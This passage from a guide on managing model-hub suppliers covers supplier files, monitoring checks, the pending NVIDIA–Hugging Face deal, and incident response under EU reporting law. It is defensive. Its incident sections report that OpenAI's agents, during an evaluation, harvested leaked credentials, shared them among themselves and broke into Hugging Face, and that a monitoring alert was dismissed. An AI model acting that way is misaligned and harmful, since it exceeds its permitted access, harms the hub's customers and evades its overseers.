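| Rank | High | Medium, while the flag is off | High |
| Service | Downloads for the approval job; private storage for the lender's models | One classifier, at one commit hash | Loads and runs the classifier |
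| Data held | Private models, member accounts, activity logs, tokens | None | None; sends usage data to the hub unless the lender turns this off |
| Assurance reports | SOC 2 Type 2 report, with its period and exceptions | None; the lender's own file review and test results | None; public code and advisories |
| Security contact | Account manager; the hub's security address | An author's university address, with no promise of a reply | The reporting route in the project's security policy |
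| Promised notice of incidents | 48 hours after the hub confirms one | None; weekly comparison with the approved revision | None; subscription to the project's advisories |
| Substitutes | Internal mirror for approved models; a second hub for new ones | Another classifier that the lender has already tested | ONNX Runtime, which runs models in the ONNX format |
| Exit plan | Copy private repositories out, delete them, cancel tokens, get written confirmation: two weeks | Keep running the mirrored copy while staff bring in the substitute: one month | Hold the last good version; convert the classifier to ONNX: one month |
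| Owner at the lender | Head of platform | Credit-model lead | Platform engineer |

"None" is a legitimate entry. An empty cell is worse because nobody can tell whether the answer is "none" or whether nobody asked.

The transformers library needs its own supplier file, even though Hugging Face maintains it, because an outage at the hub would leave an installed library working, and a flaw in the library can expose a lender that never contacts the hub. Substitutes also need checking for shared dependencies. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, depends on transformers, so switching to it would not remove a flaw in the code they share.

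### Overseeing a hub that refuses an audit

NVIDIA puts the number of companies on Hugging Face at more than 200,000, and no hub could admit auditors from all of them. Customers can still ask for several things:

- **The full SOC 2 report, with a summary of the latest independent security test.** A badge on a web page shows only that a report exists. The report itself includes the auditor's tests, any failures and the controls that customers must operate themselves. For Hugging Face, the reader should check whether the scope includes the dataset-processing workers and whether the period includes July 2026. If the period has ended, the hub can provide a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since, but that is only the hub's word.
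- **Written answers to a few precise questions.** The July 2026 intrusion suggests good ones. Do machines that open uploads hold any long-lived credentials? Does every cluster now reject privileged containers? Has anyone outside the company confirmed its account of the intrusion?
- **Contract terms.** The most useful are a deadline in hours for reporting incidents, a list of subcontractors, the return and deletion of data, and a right to leave if the hub changes hands.

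A hub's subcontractors matter because they may see the customer's files. Hugging Face's *Building for an Open Future* announces joint security work with Google that uses VirusTotal, Google Threat Intelligence and the security firm Mandiant to protect models, datasets and Spaces. VirusTotal's subscribers can read files sent to it, so a customer should ask whether anything from a private repository ever goes there.

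Hugging Face's documentation describes several controls for paying organisations. An audit log shows administrators changes to membership and repository settings. Single sign-on ties access to the organisation's own login system, so a departing employee loses access to both at once. Resource groups restrict teams to particular repositories. The Enterprise plan also offers a data processing agreement, which covers Hugging Face's duties for personal data under EU law. A free account has no audit log or negotiated contract. Plans change, so the supplier file should record when someone last checked them.

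The customer should test these controls, for example by changing a setting on a test repository and checking that the audit log records the change. The customer should also send the log to a system outside the hub, where someone who takes over an administrator's account can't reach it.

A small customer may get only standard terms and no answers to its questions. It can record the gaps and reduce its exposure by storing its private models elsewhere and using the hub only for public downloads. A bank whose critical services depend directly on the hub has less choice, because DORA requires audit rights in such contracts.

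### Continuing checks, with thresholds and owners

A yearly review would miss most changes that affect a hub user. The thresholds below are starting points, and each check needs a named person who will act on the result.

| Check | How often | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed revision | Weekly | Any change to weights, configuration or Python files | Model's owner | Read the change within 30 days, or at once if it fixes a security flaw |
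| Renamed or deleted account | Daily | One missing or redirected repository, or one missing approved commit | Security team | Stop new downloads that day and repeat the identity check |
| New CVE in a loading library | Daily | Any flaw in an installed version | Security team | Decide within two working days whether it affects the organisation |
| Days to patch | For each flaw | 7 days if a file can run code or read local files; otherwise 30 | Platform team | A manager approves any delay in writing |
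| Unused tokens | Monthly | 90 days without use | Token's owner | Revoke within a week |
| Change of ownership | Monthly | An announced sale or merger, or the transfer of a repository | Owner of the supplier file | Reopen the file within ten working days |

A short script can make the first two checks for models. Here `inventory` maps each repository's name to its approved commit hash:

```python
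from huggingface_hub import HfApi
from huggingface_hub.errors import (
    RepositoryNotFoundError, RevisionNotFoundError)

api = HfApi(token=False)
for name, approved in inventory.items():
    try:
        api.model_info(name, revision=approved)
        latest = api.model_info(name)
    except (RepositoryNotFoundError, RevisionNotFoundError) as error:
        print(name, "investigate today:", type(error).__name__)
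        continue
    if latest.id != name:
        print(name, "has moved to", latest.id)
    if latest.sha != approved:
        print(name, "has a new revision:", latest.sha)
```

The script requests the approved revision first because a stranger who has taken over an old account name will not have that commit, and the request will fail. It will also fail if the publisher has merged the repository's old commits to save space, so a failure calls for investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

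Days to patch should run from the release of the fixed version to the day the last affected machine gets it. Hugging Face fixed the transformers flaw on 4 March 2026. If a lender with 20 servers had updated 19 of them on 6 March and the last on 3 June, its average would be about six and a half days, which meets the seven-day target, but one server would have stayed vulnerable for 91 days after the fix.

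Vulnerability databases contain errors, so for the few libraries that rank high somebody should read each advisory and not rely on automatic matching alone.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The sale has not gone through. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), on 4 December the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, and regulators had not yet cleared the deal. Some coverage, such as Techzine's, misleadingly described Hugging Face as already part of NVIDIA.

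Two events in the autumn made the outcome less certain. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites two unnamed people who said US Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Stan (2026) covered the story on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) later called this an investigation into the deal, but Reuters more cautiously described the questions as part of a longer examination of NVIDIA's conduct that may lead to no action.

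Jensen Huang, who had written the announcement, left his post as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and he returned on 1 December. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the change had not derailed the plan.

An announced sale is enough to reopen the hub's file, because some of the useful steps are available only before it closes. The lender would reconsider these fields:

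- **Service.** NVIDIA's announcement promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that developers won't need NVIDIA hardware. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that these commitments are in a blog post. A customer whose contract is up for renewal can ask to have them written in. The announcement contains no commitment on prices, existing contracts, customer data or notice of incidents.
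- **Data held.** Techzine expects NVIDIA to gain first-hand knowledge of which models are deployed by whom. That matters little to a lender and a great deal to a rival chip maker. Loading from an internal mirror reduces what the hub can learn, because the hub then sees one download instead of one for each server.
- **Assurance reports.** If Hugging Face moves to NVIDIA's infrastructure, an earlier SOC 2 report will no longer describe the systems in use.
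- **Substitutes.** NVIDIA's own model catalogue, NGC, would stop being an independent alternative to the hub.
- **Financial standing.** Estrada (2026) reports that Hugging Face generates roughly $150 million a year in revenue, so the price is about 86 times revenue. A much larger owner makes it less likely that the hub will run short of money. The price also suggests that NVIDIA values the hub for its position in the industry more than for its sales.

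Opinions differ on whether NVIDIA will keep the hub neutral. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says NVIDIA might steer developers towards its own products, but quotes an investor, Michael Monaghan, who argues that neutrality keeps developers on the hub. Customers can also look at how NVIDIA has treated SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. NVIDIA bought SchedMD in December 2025 and promised to keep the software open, but AI specialists worried about access.

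The files for transformers and the datasets library need the same review, since Hugging Face's staff maintain both. NVIDIA has set aside up to $1 billion to retain employees, which lowers the risk that the maintainers leave. The libraries' open-source licences also let anyone keep developing the current code, though few users could maintain it alone.

Nothing here justifies the lender leaving the hub in December 2026. The lender should record the status as "announced, not completed" and set the next review for the closing date or 30 June 2027, whichever comes first. A sale can stay pending for more than a year. NVIDIA announced its purchase of the chip designer Arm in September 2020 and abandoned it in February 2022 after regulators objected.

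### One hub or a second source

Most programs that load a model by name depend on Hugging Face even if nobody chose it. noze notes that the hub's address is a constant in the library's code. It is technically easy to point the library to another server with the `HF_ENDPOINT` environment variable, but harder to find a server with the same models.

An internal mirror keeps approved models available. Storing sixty models of 20 GB each, or 1.2 terabytes, costs roughly $28 a month at a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte. But if the hub were closed for weeks after an attack, or changed its terms, a team with only a mirror would be limited to the models it had already copied.

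A second public source fills that gap, as many large publishers also release their weights on ModelScope, GitHub or their own websites. The commit hash will usually differ between hubs because each repository has its own history, but identical weights files will have the same SHA-256 checksum. Matching checksums are also modest evidence that nobody has tampered with either copy, unless one hub copies from the other.

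Maintaining second sources mostly takes staff time. Each extra hub has its own lookalike accounts, token settings and scanning, and needs its own supplier file. Suppose it takes two hours to confirm a model's official second source and half an hour each quarter to check it again. Covering all 60 models would take 240 hours in the first year, or six working weeks. Covering only the five models whose loss would stop a service to customers would take 20 hours.

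The second figure is easy to justify, but the first rarely is. A sensible policy is to mirror every production model, keep a confirmed second source for the high-ranked ones, and accept dependence on one hub for experiments. Some obscure models have no second source, and if one of these is high-ranked, the team needs a tested replacement instead.

Once a year, the team should block every public hub on its test systems for a day, then rebuild and start each important service. A failed build reveals a download that the inventory missed. The team should also fetch one high-ranked model from its second source and compare the checksums, because publishers sometimes stop updating the copy that fewer people use.

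## Responding when a hub or publisher is compromised

A security incident involving a model hub may be a break-in at the hub, a publisher's account or repository turning malicious, or a leak of one of the organisation's own tokens. Each puts different things at risk and calls for a different first action.

| Event | How users usually find out | What is at risk | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders break into the hub | The hub's announcement, often days later | Private repositories, stored secrets and tokens; perhaps public files | Revoke tokens |
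| A publisher's repository turns malicious | A security firm's report or a failed check | Machines that opened the file, and everything they could read | Disconnect those machines and withdraw the revision from the internal mirror |
| The organisation's own token leaks | A secret scanner, or a commit that nobody recognises | Whatever the token could read or change | Revoke the token everywhere |

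Exposed user credentials can help attackers compromise the hub itself. According to OpenAI's incident report, on 10 July 2026 one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 users' hub credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, and it shared the credentials with other agents. The agents then used exposed credentials and flaws in the hub's software to break in.

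### What Hugging Face told users in 2024

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces and said it suspected that somebody had read some of the secrets developers store there. It had revoked some hub tokens found among those secrets and e-mailed their owners. It advised everyone else to replace any key or token and to consider switching to fine-grained tokens. It also reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

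The notice did not give the number of affected Spaces or the date the access began, so developers could not tell how far back to search their logs. Hugging Face could revoke only its own tokens, so only the developer could replace a cloud key or database password held in a Space. Developers who received no e-mail still had reason to do so.

### The July 2026 intrusion, from detection to confirmed damage

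| Date in 2026 | What happened | What users learned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Intruders had reached some internal datasets and service credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible | Who had done it |
| 27 July | Hugging Face published its technical report | How the agents got in, and which customer data they reached |
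| 26 August | OpenAI published its own report | The agents had gone further than the earlier accounts showed |

The recorded activity ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. The agents first read secrets from a processing worker on 11 July. A customer who replaced every token on the day of the disclosure did so five days after that first theft.

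Accounts of the detection differ. noze reports that several security tools raised alerts but nobody connected them in time. According to Hatagale, Hugging Face's system connected the alerts but failed to raise the severity and page the staff on call. Hatagale's account fits the fix Hugging Face announced, which was to page someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents were busiest on a Saturday, when they took 7,677 of about 17,600 recorded actions.

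OpenAI missed warnings too. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's research systems, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. It connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, after another alert.

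Hugging Face's technical report confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The only other customer records they read were metadata about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) gives a smaller number, three partial datasets, because it counts only what the agents extracted.

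Two copies of the report's summary also describe the five datasets differently. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a version in which the datasets held solutions to the tests OpenAI was using. Schneier on Security quotes one in which their names and files only "suggest a connection" to those tests. Hugging Face seems to have edited the text, so a customer should keep a dated copy of each disclosure in the hub's supplier file.

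OpenAI's August report adds that the agents ran code on 41 processing workers and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The agents' pull request, described earlier, was never merged and its branch was deleted, which helps explain why Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised branches.

On 25 September, independent researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They had recovered more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data from a public link-shortening service, where the links had stayed readable for over two months. Some of this material contained Hugging Face access keys. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had revoked the keys in July, although it had not known about these links. Containing an attack does not retrieve stolen credentials, so anyone whose token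 might have been stolen has to revoke it.

### The response, in order

The team should work through these steps from a machine that has not opened the suspect file. If malicious code may still be running on another machine, the team should disconnect that machine first, because the code could steal replacement tokens as they arrive.

1. **Revoke write tokens.** A thief can use them to publish in the organisation's name. Start with administrators' tokens and those that cover several repositories. Record each token's name, scope and last use before deleting it. SSH keys registered with the hub can also upload files, and they keep working after every token has gone, so remove those too.
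2. **Revoke tokens in shared or automated systems.** These include build servers, shared notebooks and hosted applications, where many people or programs can read a token and odd use attracts little attention. Replace the other services' keys stored in the same places. Personal read-only tokens come last.
3. **Search the logs from the earliest possible exposure.** Look for commits, members, tokens and trust rules that nobody recognises, and for downloads of private repositories. The disclosure date is the wrong place to start.
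4. **Compare current files with stored hashes.** Check the internal mirror, the public revisions that the organisation has approved, and its own published models.
5. **Rebuild the machines that opened the suspect file.** Save a copy of the disk for investigators, wipe the machine and replace every credential it could read. If a machine only downloaded the file, deleting the file is enough.
6. **Look for models built from it.** The bill of materials should list each model's ancestors, including the parents of fine-tuned, quantized and merged versions.

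For step 3, a token may have been exposed long before the hub's breach. OpenAI found that, during unrelated training runs in May, its agents had used Hugging Face tokens that their owners had accidentally made public. On 26 May the agents used six of them in requests to create a repository, and one to set up a small application that relayed web traffic. An owner who searched from 9 July would have missed this. If a token was in a notebook that went public in March, the search starts in March.

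Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* reports that Hugging Face had not published its indicators of compromise, the technical traces that identify an attacker. Customers in July therefore could not search for the attackers' addresses, so they had to know their own normal activity and investigate exceptions to it.

Teams that plan to use a language model to analyze attack logs should test it on real malicious material before an incident, as SANS Internet Storm Center advises. When Hugging Face tried commercial models, their safeguards blocked logs full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

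In step 4, the hashes have to come from the organisation's own records. An intruder with enough control of the hub to change a file might also change the hash that the hub displays. On the mirror, one command recalculates the checksums and reports any that differ:

```bash
sha256sum --check approved.sha256
```

The organisation should take the approved list from the separate system that holds it. For models it has published, it compares the hub's files with the checksums from its release job. If a file has changed, the organisation restores the good version and warns users not to load the bad revision, which may remain in the history.

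The cache shows which machines downloaded a revision, but not always which ones loaded it, so the team should assume that a cached file was loaded unless logs show otherwise. In step 6, the team should retrain an important derived model from the last good revision, even if the model was saved only as safetensors, because malicious code in the training job may have altered its weights.

Most users would need only the first four steps after a breach like the one in July, because Hugging Face found no altered public files. A malicious repository requires all six steps, starting with the affected machines and their credentials. After a token leak, the team revokes the token and uses the logs to trace its use.

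### People who downloaded a removed repository

Users should not expect a hub to warn them when it removes a repository they have downloaded. Hugging Face has announced no such service, and it would have no contact details for many of them, because anyone can download an unrestricted public model without an account. Its notices in 2024 and 2026 promised to contact people whose own tokens or data were involved. A reader of the July disclosure asked in the comments for a feed of future security notices and received no answer there. Users of smaller hubs should also assume they will not be notified unless the hub's documentation promises it.

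Removing a repository from the hub also doesn't affect copies cached on a user's machine, which may keep loading. The daily check for missing repositories is therefore the most dependable warning. When a repository is missing, someone should search for reports of why, since the hub may have removed it for malware or its publisher may simply have deleted it.

If an attacker has used a publisher's repository to spread malicious files, the publisher can see a download count but not a list of people to warn. The publisher should remove the files but keep the repository, with a notice that lists the bad commit hashes and the dates when each was available. Former users can then compare those hashes with their caches.

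### Who has to report, and how quickly

Three EU laws set reporting deadlines for organisations affected by an incident, but none requires a report just because a hub the organisation uses has been breached.

| Law and event | Who reports | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, major incident | Banks, insurers and other financial entities | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 72 hours after submitting the first | One month after the second |
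| NIS2, significant incident | Organisations in its listed sectors, under national law | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second |
| Cyber Resilience Act, actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
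| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident affecting a product's security | The same manufacturers | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second |

Financial entities report under DORA instead of NIS2. DORA's second deadline runs from the first report, while under the other laws it runs from awareness of the incident. A financial entity that classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours still has four hours from that decision to submit its first report. The supervisor will probably ask why the decision took so long.

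Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident is major if it affects critical services and involves successful malicious access that may lead to data loss. It can also be major if it meets two or more other thresholds, such as those for the number of clients affected or the cost. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

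Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a malicious model counts as a severe incident for a manufacturer if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the manufacturer's product or a user's systems. A flaw in a loading library inside the product falls under the Act's rules for actively exploited vulnerabilities once attackers exploit it.

### A bank's timeline, starting on a Thursday

In this invented example, a bank in the EU reads at 09:00 on Thursday 14 January 2027 that intruders had access to the model hub it uses throughout the previous weekend. The bank keeps private models there, including one that supports its credit decisions, and a build server holds a write token for the hub.

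| Hours from the start | Time | Action or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday 09:00 | Staff read the announcement and open an incident record |
| 1 | Thursday 10:00 | Staff have revoked the write token and the other automated tokens; production keeps running from the internal mirror |
| 4 | Thursday 13:00 | Logs show that somebody used the write token on Sunday to download the credit model and a sample of customers' transactions |
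| 6 | Thursday 15:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major |
| 10 | Thursday 19:00 | **DORA first report due**; the bank submits it an hour early, at 18:00 |
| 24 | Friday 09:00 | DORA's 24-hour limit for the first report; it would have set the deadline only if the bank had classified the incident between 05:00 and 09:00 on Friday |
| 76 | Sunday 13:00 | **Data protection report due**, 72 hours after the bank learned that personal data was involved |
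| 81 | Sunday 18:00 | **DORA second report due**, 72 hours after the first |
| 825 | Wednesday 17 February, 18:00 | **DORA final report due**, if the bank submitted the second exactly on time |

The bank classifies the incident as major because a thief got into a service that supports its credit decisions and took data from it. The bank could argue that it became aware of an incident of its own only at 13:00, when it found the download. Counting from 09:00 is safer and does not bring the deadline forward in this case, because the four-hour limit after classification expires first.

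The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, sets the data protection deadline, and this notification goes to a different authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, so the bank should check the text in force. Under DORA, the bank must also tell its clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests.

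DORA's technical standard on reporting lets some financial entities wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend, but banks cannot do this for the first two reports. The second report is due even if the bank has learned nothing new. A bank's incident plan therefore needs to name someone who can write and submit a report on a weekend.

An energy company that made the same discovery at 13:00 and judged the incident significant under NIS2 would have to send its early warning by hour 28 and its fuller notification by hour 76. The bank would have to file an additional report under the Cyber Resilience Act only if the incident affected a product it supplies, such as a mobile app that contains the model.

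If the log search had found nothing, the bank would have had no incident of its own to report. It would still have recorded which logs it searched, the period they covered and who decided that it was unaffected. The bank might have had to change that decision, because in July 2026 the public account of the damage grew for weeks after the first disclosure.
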